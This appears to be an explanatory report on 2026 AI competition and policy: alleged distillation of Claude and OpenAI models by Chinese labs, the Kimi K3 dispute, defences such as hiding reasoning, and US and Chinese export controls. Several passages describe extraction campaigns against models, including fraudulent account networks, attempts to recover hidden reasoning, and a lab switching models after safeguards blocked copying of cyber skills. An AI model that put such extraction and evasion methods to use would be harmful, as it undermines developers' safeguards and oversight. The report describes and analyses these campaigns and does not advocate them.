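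The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor way to rank the companies. DeepSeek's alleged daily rate in July was more than three times Moonshot's average. The counts also don't equal the number of training examples, since one coding task can take dozens of exchanges. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

Anthropic said it identified the companies by comparing internet addresses, payment methods and the data attached to requests. It said some of this information matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

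These details make it likely that people at the named companies collected Claude's outputs on a large scale. But Anthropic competes with those companies and has not published the logs, so outsiders have to trust its attribution. The effect on the companies' models is much less certain. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but has not estimated how much this improved them.

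### Did Moonshot AI distil Kimi K3?

On 22 July 2026, six days after K3's launch, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several AI experts objected that he had given no justification. Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in the 15 days between Fable 5's public release on 1 July and K3's launch.

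Fable 5 in fact first came out five weeks before K3, although a government order suspended access for about three of those weeks. This was too little time to build K3 around Fable's outputs, but perhaps enough to use some in the last stage of training. Xian's reply also doesn't address Anthropic's older models. Anthropic says that in one ten-day period Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude, the vast majority of them to Opus, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic's evidence is therefore stronger for the general charge that Moonshot distilled Claude than for the narrower charge that it distilled Fable.

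On 30 September, OpenAI accused people associated with Moonshot of trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says the extraction attempts began in the first week of July. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to the people associated with Moonshot but did not know whether one group was behind all of it. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot.

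The campaign that OpenAI says was led by actors linked to Moonshot AI can't explain K3's performance at launch. Activity peaked on 24 and 25 July, with 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users. That was more than a week after K3 came out, so any reasoning obtained then could only have helped a later model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI gave no success rate and said the attempts had not necessarily worked.

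Moonshot AI gave its main reply on 21 July, before the White House accusation, when its head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, said that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture and that it was not a distilled copy of existing models. This could be true even if Moonshot had used some of Claude's outputs. Taboga found that the company had neither confirmed nor denied using such data in K3's training. China's commerce ministry has said that such accusations have no factual or legal basis, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*.

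Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, attacked the release of Moonshot's K3 for reducing the commercial return on frontier models but said distillation alone could not produce its performance, according to *新模型爆火，月之暗面首次回应模型蒸馏、暂停新客订阅等质疑* (林, 2026). His statement is more persuasive than Moonshot's own denial because he works for a competitor with an interest in the opposite conclusion.

K3's behaviour also offers circumstantial evidence. Soon after Moonshot AI released the model, a screenshot spread in which it called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, then analysed K3's answers statistically and found that it did so in a significant share of them. This is consistent with K3 having been trained on Claude's outputs, but it could also have learned the name from Claude conversations posted online.

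K3's weakness in computer security is harder to interpret. It scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for cyberattacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of such attacks. The government testers who measured the gap did not draw this conclusion. Anthropic's own research is also evidence against it, since it found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little on those subjects. K3 may simply have had less training in computer security.

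As a rough estimate, Moonshot's 23 million exchanges would contain 46 billion tokens of output if they averaged 2,000 each, or about 0.3% of the text Moonshot used to pre-train Kimi K2. At Claude Opus 4.8's price of $25 per million output tokens, they would cost $1.15 million, plus the cost of the input. The outputs could not replace pre-training, but the practice is tempting because they would be a large and cheap supply of examples for fine-tuning.

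### Does imitation break down on long tasks?

Taboga gives a theoretical reason to expect copying to fail on long tasks. A student model learns from situations its teacher reached. Once the student makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, it is in a situation its training examples do not cover, so further mistakes become more likely.

Suppose the student has a probability *e* of departing from what the teacher would do at each step, and that steps are independent. The probability of at least one departure in a task of *T* steps is:

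1 − (1 − e)^T

If the error rate per step, *e*, is 1%, the probability of at least one error is about 10% over ten steps, 63% over 100 and 99% over 500. A student that looks almost as good as its teacher on short questions could therefore fail most long tasks.

The formula overstates the risk of failure if the student can recover. A departure may be harmless, or even better than the teacher's choice. A programmer's wrong edit does little damage if the next test exposes it. If the student notices and repairs nine out of ten departures, the rate of lasting errors falls to 0.1% per step, and the chance of failure over 100 steps drops from 63% to about 10%.

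Reinforcement learning can teach a student model to recover from its own mistakes, because the student practises in the situations those mistakes create. Imitating a leader's outputs first helps because the student then succeeds at some of its early attempts and gets useful scores from them. Without that training, it may fail every time and learn nothing. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning to train its distilled R1 models, but expected that adding it would improve them substantially.

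The teacher model can also correct the student model directly. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed Claude conversations between their own models and users. If so, Claude's responses covered situations that those models had reached, which would remove part of the mismatch Taboga describes.

K3 ranked second to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, which tests long business projects that end in documents such as spreadsheets and presentations. A model trained purely by imitation would be expected to do badly on long tasks in general, and K3's results do not show that pattern. Either K3 owed little to imitation, or Moonshot's large reinforcement learning programme corrected the weaknesses that imitation left. The test scores are consistent with both explanations.

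In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 finished all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American model did so in six or seven. If every step were equally hard, K3 would be failing about 7% of steps and the American model between 1% and 2%. Small differences in reliability compound over a long task, whether or not imitation caused them.

There is little published evidence on how much the gains from distillation carry over to long tasks. Anthropic reports that its own experiments produced "significant uplift" in agentic work, coding and reasoning, using fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It gives no scores, so readers cannot compare the gain with DeepSeek's results on short questions.

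### Data that a follower cannot copy from answers

A leader also has data that never appears in its models' outputs. Taboga lists Google's web index and YouTube, xAI's posts from X and coding data from Cursor, and Meta's social networks. Alibaba and Tencent have comparable collections, so some Chinese companies have this advantage too.

Conversations with customers may be more useful for training than a larger amount of text. They show what people want from a model, where it fails and which corrections users accept. A cheap or free model can attract users who supply these conversations. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model to collect coding sessions that it could then run through Claude.

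Open-weight developers give up some of this advantage because they do not receive the conversations people have with their models on other companies' servers. An open-weight model can therefore become very popular without its developer gaining much new training data.

Licensed and private data can be expensive. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle claims over its use of their books, according to Fortune (2026). The settlement covered past copying, so it is only a rough guide to the price of a licence, but few start-ups could afford that much.

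A follower can partly make up for a shortage of data by using its data more efficiently. Huang said that the world's usable training data had nearly run out, and that a new optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training) let Moonshot get the results of 40 trillion tokens from 20 trillion. A leader that adopted the same method would benefit just as much.

Tasks built for reinforcement learning are becoming another important kind of data. Each task needs a problem, a working environment and a reliable way to score the result. A follower cannot recover a leader's tasks from the answers its model gives, but it can ask that model to help build new ones. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to develop training environments and that Z.ai used it to write tasks, solutions and tests. Such help weakens the leader's advantage, although the follower still needs chips to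 run the tasks and experts to find faulty ones.

### Hiding the reasoning

Developers of closed models now hide or summarise their models' reasoning because training on it helps a copier more than training on the answers alone. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, while the reasoning contains hundreds of steps for the copier's model to imitate.

Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer. At $25 per million output tokens, a copier pays about 26 cents. If the developer hides the reasoning, the copier pays the same but gets only 500 tokens to train on, so each usable token costs 21 times as much. The copier can still train its model on the answers, but the model then has to learn the intermediate steps through reinforcement learning, which takes more computing power.

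Independent researchers who tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July 2026 recovered some of the models' hidden reasoning. They could not do it again after the companies acknowledged their report. While such a gap is open, a follower can collect good examples to train on.

Taboga argues that hiding reasoning makes copying more expensive without making ordinary use more expensive. That is true of the price, but honest customers pay for reasoning they can't read. Without it, they have a harder time seeing where an answer went wrong or whether the model misunderstood the request. Since Claude Fable 5.1, developers with new API accounts have also been unable to change the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a long conversation. Some developers edit these for ordinary reasons, such as removing material that is no longer relevant.

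Other defences try to identify the copier. Semafor reports that OpenAI looks for users who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of artificial training data. A company testing a model before buying it might also score its responses, so stricter detection is likely to catch some honest customers. Anthropic can require suspicious users to prove their identity.

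Banning accounts one at a time has little lasting effect. Anthropic found a single reseller network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, and new accounts replaced the ones Anthropic closed. The company now tries to trace the traffic to an organisation and act against all of that organisation's accounts together. Safeguards on the model can also help. According to Anthropic, Z.ai gave up trying to copy Fable's computer security skills because the model's safeguards spoiled the results, then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model.

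The surest defence is not to release a model to the public. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it offers only to selected organisations. Few companies could protect all their models this way, because a model has to reach customers to earn money. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from its newest models, which followers have the most reason to copy.

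## How has the United States government responded?

Most of the large American measures were under way before low-cost models caused alarm. R1 and K3 directly prompted official statements, bans on using DeepSeek on government devices, and several bills. The chip rules are part of an effort that began in October 2022 to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies. Both supporters and critics of that effort found new arguments in low-cost Chinese models.

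### The diffusion rule of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before DeepSeek released R1, the Biden administration announced a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and models. It came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, and became known as the AI diffusion rule.

The Biden administration's export control rule exempted some allies and supply chains. Elsewhere, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally have approved chip exports until a country reached a set allocation, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. BIS would normally have refused licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models anywhere outside a short list of allied countries. This restriction covered even a foreign company's model if the company had trained it in facilities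 built around American chips, according to National Law Review.

The rule exempted open-weight models, so it would have limited where OpenAI could store its best models but still let Meta publish Llama's weights for anyone to download.

Ned Finkle, Nvidia's head of government affairs, objected that the rule covered technology already found in gaming computers and would weaken American competitiveness. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, asked the incoming Trump administration to withdraw it. After protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

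That announcement did not repeal the rule, which stayed in the federal regulations for another 18 months. BIS could have started enforcing it again without notice. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the announcement was itself a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress.

### Reactions to R1

On 27 January 2025, the day Nvidia's shares fell 17%, President Trump told House Republicans that DeepSeek's release of R1 "should be a wake-up call for our industries". He also called cheaper methods a positive development, because American companies could use them too. He announced no new policy with these remarks.

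Federal and state bodies quickly restricted the use of DeepSeek. The US Navy told its staff not to use it. Texas banned the app from state devices on 31 January, and New York and Virginia did the same in February. In Congress, Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood proposed a ban on all federal devices. The main fear was that the app would send officials' data to servers in China. A ban on the app does not cover the model's weights, which an agency could run on its own computers without sending any data to DeepSeek.

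Senator Josh Hawley's bill of 29 January 2025 went much further. It would have banned imports of AI technology developed in China, which could have made it illegal to download R1's weights.

The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, falls between these two approaches. A federal council would keep a list of AI made by companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Federal agencies could not buy or use anything on the list, except for purposes such as research and testing. Unlike a ban on the app, the bill would cover a Chinese model running on an American server, but private companies could still use such models. Congress had not passed the bill as a separate law by the end of 2025, but the defence authorisation act signed that December barred DeepSeek's AI from the Pentagon's systems.

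The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Trump had ordered it on 23 January, after R1's release but before the market fell, so the plan as a whole was not a response to the shock, although its support for open models is more likely to have been. The plan argued that the United States needed leading open models based on American values because such models could become global standards in business and research. It proposed giving start-ups and academics easier access to computing power, and left developers to decide whether to publish their weights. It also told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and called for stricter enforcement of the chip controls.

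### The H20 and H200 chips

BIS compares chips by total processing performance (TPP). It is roughly the number of operations a chip can carry out per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 and H200 can each do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

TPP = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of about 2,400. The company designed it for China after American rules blocked its best chips and then the H800, which DeepSeek used for V3.

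On 9 April 2025 BIS told Nvidia in a private letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip to China "for the indefinite future". The letter became public only through Nvidia's filing to investors, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. In July the government reversed its position, again with no public document, and sales resumed. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales.

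R1 probably contributed to the April decision. Two days after Nvidia's shares fell, Bloomberg reported that officials were discussing limits on the H20. But April was the third time the government had restricted the best chip Nvidia could still sell in China, and the first two were before R1 existed.

BIS then loosened its controls. Until January 2026 it presumed that it would refuse licences to export chips such as the H200 to China. Since 15 January it has considered each application on its merits, as Loveless explains in *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China* (2026). The government takes a 25% cut of the sales. The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 that also meet a limit on memory speed, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, is well above the TPP limit, at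 about 36,000.

A licence comes with conditions:

- Making the chips for China must not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed 50% of shipments to American customers, according to the rule's text in the Federal Register. If Nvidia supplied 400,000 H200s for use in the United States, it could send at most 200,000 to China.
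- The buyer has to screen its own customers, so that banned organisations cannot use the chips remotely.
- Cloud companies must promise not to transfer the weights of models trained on the chips.
- An independent laboratory in the United States has to check the chips' performance, according to BIS (2026).

Nine months after stopping sales of the H20 to China, the government created a way to sell a chip there that was more than six times as powerful. No new low-cost model prompted the change. Supporters of the sales, including Nvidia, argued that Chinese developers would otherwise buy from Huawei, and that the United States was better off if they depended on American hardware.

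### The letter of 12 June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models instead of chips. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which were only days old. Anthropic suspended access. A second letter on 26 June exempted certain "trusted partners". Fable 5 became available again on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions.

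The government published neither letter. The first reportedly relied on the 2018 export control law and on rules against helping foreign military intelligence, although the diffusion rule's unenforced control on closed weights was still in the regulations. OpenAI also reportedly agreed to let the government approve or reject some of its customers.

The letter came five weeks before K3 and concerned two expensive American models, so it was not a reaction to a low-cost model. But it made cheap Chinese models more attractive. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights during the suspension, which gave foreign customers an alternative that no American official could switch off. At that month's G7 summit, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that the power to cut customers off overnight would damage American AI companies as well as the economies that relied on them.

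### Reactions to Kimi K3

Soon after the launch, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* described the choice K3 had created for the administration. Tougher safety rules could slow American developers while Chinese developers sped up, but looser rules could allow the release of dangerous capabilities.

Three officials reacted to K3, but none of their statements changed the law. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, argued against slowing down. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited CAISI, although its tests of K3 had covered only computer security. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5.

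K3 also revived proposals to restrict Chinese models and to act against distillation. The government's usual tool, the Entity List, is poorly suited to this because it limits what companies can export to a listed organisation but does not stop Americans from using what that organisation publishes. BIS put Z.ai on the list in January 2025, but American companies could still download its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026, and some did.

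A ban on using Chinese weights would need new legal powers and would be hard to enforce against copies that companies already have. It would also affect American businesses that build on Chinese models, such as Cursor and Lindy. On 24 July, two days after Kratsios made his accusation, American companies published an open letter defending open-weight models.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

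For years Chinese companies could not legally buy the best American chips but could apparently rent time on them in other countries. As BIS tightened its controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres there supplied computing power to China over the internet, without the chips entering the country.

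BIS had already closed part of this route. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this rule on 31 May. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could therefore buy the chips only if the exporter had a licence, but the guidance left open whether the subsidiary could rent them from someone else.

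On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule on renting remote access to advanced chips, which took effect three days later. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the rule's purpose as making it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. The text refers to AI as "super intelligence", following an executive order that changed the term.

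#### Who needs a licence

The rule applies to anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips, or servers containing them, and knows that they are going to a data centre that serves companies based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A company counts as based there if its headquarters or ultimate parent is there. The data centre can be anywhere in the world.

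A supplier cannot avoid the rule by not asking questions. It must obtain records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre refuses to provide them, that is a warning sign the supplier must resolve before going ahead. The rule also covers access through a middleman. If a European company rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company, the data centre may still be supplying the Chinese company.

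The obligation continues after delivery. If a data centre bought its chips for European customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. A data centre that was already serving such Chinese customers must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, within 90 days (by 17 February 2027) to continue, according to AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026). BIS decides applications case by case, so the rule is not an outright ban.

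Computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social networks, is exempt if the company files a notice with BIS.

#### What 12 million units of TPP means

A licence is necessary only if the data centre gives the restricted customers access to more than 12 million units of TPP in total. In H100s or H200s, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

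The Vanguard USA (2026) cites TechCrunch's rounder figure of about 750. With the faster B200, the limit comes after about 330 chips.

A company with 750 H100s could still repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about five months. That run took 2.79 million GPU-hours on H800s, which have about the same TPP as H100s. The 20,000 H200s that Moonshot reportedly used for K3 would be more than 26 times the threshold.

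Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the chips between buildings. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres that share computing resources or workloads. However, AnJie Broad finds that the text does not settle whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all customers combined. Suppose a data centre in Japan rents 500 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies. Each has access to 7.9 million units, but together they have 15.8 million.

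#### The rest of the rule

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that the chips will end up in China. This applies to any quantity, even below the 12 million threshold. Chips for companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence for chips that Microsoft could install in Malaysia without one.

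The rule makes it harder for chip factories and packaging firms to treat an advanced chip as uncontrolled when its designer is in one of these five countries or a restricted country. It also formally repeals the diffusion rule, including the control on closed weights. BIS can threaten import restrictions or tighter export rules against countries that tolerate evasion. BIS issued guidance on 1 December, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

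#### Does BIS have the power to do this?

BIS describes the rule as "a logical extension of existing controls". It also argues that renting such chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, because a chip installed abroad to serve a Chinese company was already "for" that company. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deals contestable.

BIS's own past advice supports the critics. It used to tell companies that providing computing power was outside its rules because the provider did not send the user any goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The House of Representatives passed that bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy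 Shift* (2026). A company that challenges the November rule in court could cite both BIS's earlier advice and its request to Congress.

#### Was it a response to Kimi K3?

Commerce was working on a replacement for the diffusion rule months before K3 launched. It sent a draft to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. On 14 July, two days before the launch, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that action on AI and chips was coming.

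K3 may have strengthened the case for acting, since the government says Moonshot rented computing power abroad. But a scandal involving Nvidia came closer in time to the rule than K3 did. *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before the rule appeared, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of the Singapore company Megaspeed. American officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The dates suggest that the scandal affected the rule's timing, but no official has confirmed this.

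BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed over whether to issue it. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

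### Four aims that conflict

American policy has swung back and forth partly because officials and companies want different things:

- Deny China computing power. The Biden administration pursued this with the diffusion rule, as did the Treasury and the National Security Council in November 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued after R1 that chip controls had become more important, because a Chinese developer with efficient methods would gain even more from extra chips.
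- Compete for customers. Nvidia wants foreign developers to build on American chips, and Sacks wants American developers to move faster. Jacob Helberg of the State Department promised on 1 December that trustworthy foreign partners would keep their access to American technology, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*.
- Protect American data and models. The sponsors of the device bans argue for this, as do Anthropic and OpenAI when they ask for action against distillation.
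- Stay open. The AI Action Plan and the companies behind the letter of 24 July want Americans to be free to publish and use open weights.

The first two aims conflict in the H200 policy, because every chip that Nvidia sells in China also gives a Chinese developer more computing power. The licence conditions are an attempt at a compromise. It is disputed whether such controls lengthen the American lead.

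Protection can also work against competition. The June letter kept Anthropic's strongest models from foreign users, including paying customers in allied countries. A ban on Chinese models would have a similar weakness, because it would reduce competition for American developers at home while customers elsewhere could still choose the cheaper model.

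## How have China and other governments responded?

China has supported open models for years, but in October 2026 it proposed export licences for its most advanced ones. Governments elsewhere mostly restricted DeepSeek's app, because it sends users' data to China, but not its downloadable models. Several also began funding their own AI.

### Why China backed open models

Chinese national plans have encouraged open-source AI since 2017. According to Luong, the "AI+" initiative of August 2025 set targets for using AI in science, industry and public services. In January 2025, state-backed investors set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion).

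Local governments also provide support. Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have each invested millions in open-source AI. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half. Some cities subsidize the users of models with computing vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for rented chips. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan in these vouchers in July 2025.

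Developers had commercial reasons to publish their weights too. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that a company with few chips struggles to serve customers and train its next model at the same time. Open weights let other companies' computers take on some of that load. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, sees this as an advantage for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

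Openness also helped companies that were little known abroad, though they gave up revenue in return. A buyer can test downloaded weights without sending data to an unfamiliar supplier, and a popular release attracts investors and staff. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

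### Did public support make the models cheap?

Public support may have lowered prices somewhat, but it cannot explain most of the gap with American models. For example, if an AI chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts and power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, an hour's electricity costs 12 cents. An electricity discount of half would save 6 cents, or 3% of the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for renting a chip. Data centres in the provinces offering the discount also ran at only 20–30% of capacity, so the discount may have reached few developers.

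Prices outside China are better evidence. The American start-up Lindy pays an American host to run DeepSeek's model, and it still reported a tenfold saving even though the host gets no Chinese electricity subsidy. Chinese support could have helped pay for training, which such hosts don't have to fund because the weights are free. But DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and its efficient designs reduce costs wherever its models run.

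Prices also vary widely among Chinese developers that can draw on similar programmes. In Taboga's tests, for example, the costs of K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 differed more than threefold. Luong adds that Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software, which pushes prices down even without a subsidy.

### The draft export controls of October 2026

In a July 2026 speech, Chinese leader Xi Jinping called for open-source AI and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster concluded that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two. The government could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and K3, so it evidently did not consider any of them an unacceptable risk.

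On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Six of the AI technologies would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). The six include software that generates malicious code for attacking critical infrastructure. The 17 include some AI chip designs and methods for linking more than 10,000 accelerators, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

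The licensed group also includes the core technology of large models, such as their weights, source code and architecture. A model falls under this rule if it meets any one of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 FLOP to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten at the time of export, on a measure such as overall performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

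According to Bloomberg's report, published in The Straits Times as *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, the size and ranking tests apply only to models trained on "important data", a legal category for information that could endanger national security or the economy if leaked. Both law firms treat training on such data as a separate reason for needing a licence. Their reading would make the rule much broader. ChinaTalk (2026) also describes the three tests without Bloomberg's condition.

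The compute figure matches the one in the American diffusion rule. No Chinese model had reached it by 20 October, and the largest had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, according to ChinaTalk. The ranking test is the vaguest of the three, because the draft names no ranking body and rankings often disagree. It could apply to models much smaller than K3. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai had no model above two trillion parameters, but each had one among the five most used on OpenRouter in July.

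#### What stays outside the controls

Foreign customers could still use restricted models through an API, an app or a website, because the technology stays in China. The rule also does not cover technology already made public through open release or academic papers. American officials took nearly the opposite approach in June 2026, when they cut off foreigners' access to two closed models.

Publishing new weights would require only an automatic licence. The commerce ministry told Xinhua that companies could in most cases export as soon as they had filed. The same would apply to a Chinese company running a restricted model in its own data centre abroad. Handing the weights to a foreign customer would need a licence even if the Chinese company kept the intellectual property.

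Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute warned that the paperwork could delay or prevent partnerships with global cloud companies (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). He also said it was unclear what immediate clearance would mean in practice.

#### Would the rule cover Kimi K3?

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it meets the size test. It also ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index at its release, so it would have met the ranking test then. It almost certainly falls short on compute. By the usual rule of thumb, pre-training K3 with 10^26 FLOP would have required:

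10^26 ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 160 trillion tokens

That is about ten times as much text as Moonshot AI used for Kimi K2. But a model needs to meet only one test, so K3 would need a licence if Moonshot had kept it private. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, which puts them outside the controls. Any unpublished core technology, such as intermediate versions saved during training, would still be covered.

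Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the same size but came out after the draft. Under the proposed rule, Moonshot would have needed an automatic licence to publish it.

#### Registration has already begun

One part of the announcement took effect at once, on 16 October. Companies must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or transfer control of it to a foreign owner, even if the deal was already under way. Registration gives the ministry information about exports but, unlike an export licensing requirement, no power to refuse them.

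The form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. If so, a company might have to register before uploading weights for anyone to download.

The consultation closed on 15 November. Two days later, an opinion article in the state newspaper Global Times, *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, still described the controls as a proposal. On 20 November, Akin considered both the list of technologies and the activities requiring registration unsettled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, also treats the changes as proposals, but it describes the consultation as still open, so the firm may have written it earlier.

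### Are Chinese developers closing their models?

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November without publishing its weights, the clearest sign of a move towards closed models. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, enough to meet the draft's size test. Alibaba promised to release smaller versions soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

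Qwen4-Max is inexpensive even though its weights are closed. It costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). Those prices are 50% and 70% below K3's, respectively.

The draft controls may have influenced Alibaba, but the timing is weak evidence because Alibaba had also kept Qwen 3.6 Max closed in April, six months before the draft. Alibaba runs a large cloud business, so it has a commercial reason to make customers use its best model on its own cloud.

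Moonshot, by contrast, published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 5 November, after registration had begun, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. ChinaTalk had predicted that the exemption for public technology would encourage companies to rush out large models before the rule became final. The release fits that prediction, but Moonshot has published its main models since 2025, so it needed no new reason to publish this one.

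Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reduced their models' offensive computer security skills. This is hard to judge from Moonshot's own tests, in which K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% on ExploitBench, compared with the 32.2% reported for K3 in July. Different test conditions could explain part of the rise, but the score does not suggest that K3.1 Pro has little offensive skill.

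### Restrictions on DeepSeek outside China

Most restrictions outside the United States came within a month of R1's release.

| Place | Date in 2025 | Measure | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January | The data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | Privacy |
| Taiwan | 31 January | The digital ministry told public bodies not to use DeepSeek | Information security |
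| Australia | 4 February | The Home Affairs department ordered federal bodies to remove DeepSeek from their devices and systems | Government security |
| South Korea | 15 February | The privacy regulator had new downloads of the app suspended | Privacy |
| Germany | 27 June | Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content | Privacy |
| Czech Republic | 9 July | The government barred state bodies from using DeepSeek's products | Computer security |

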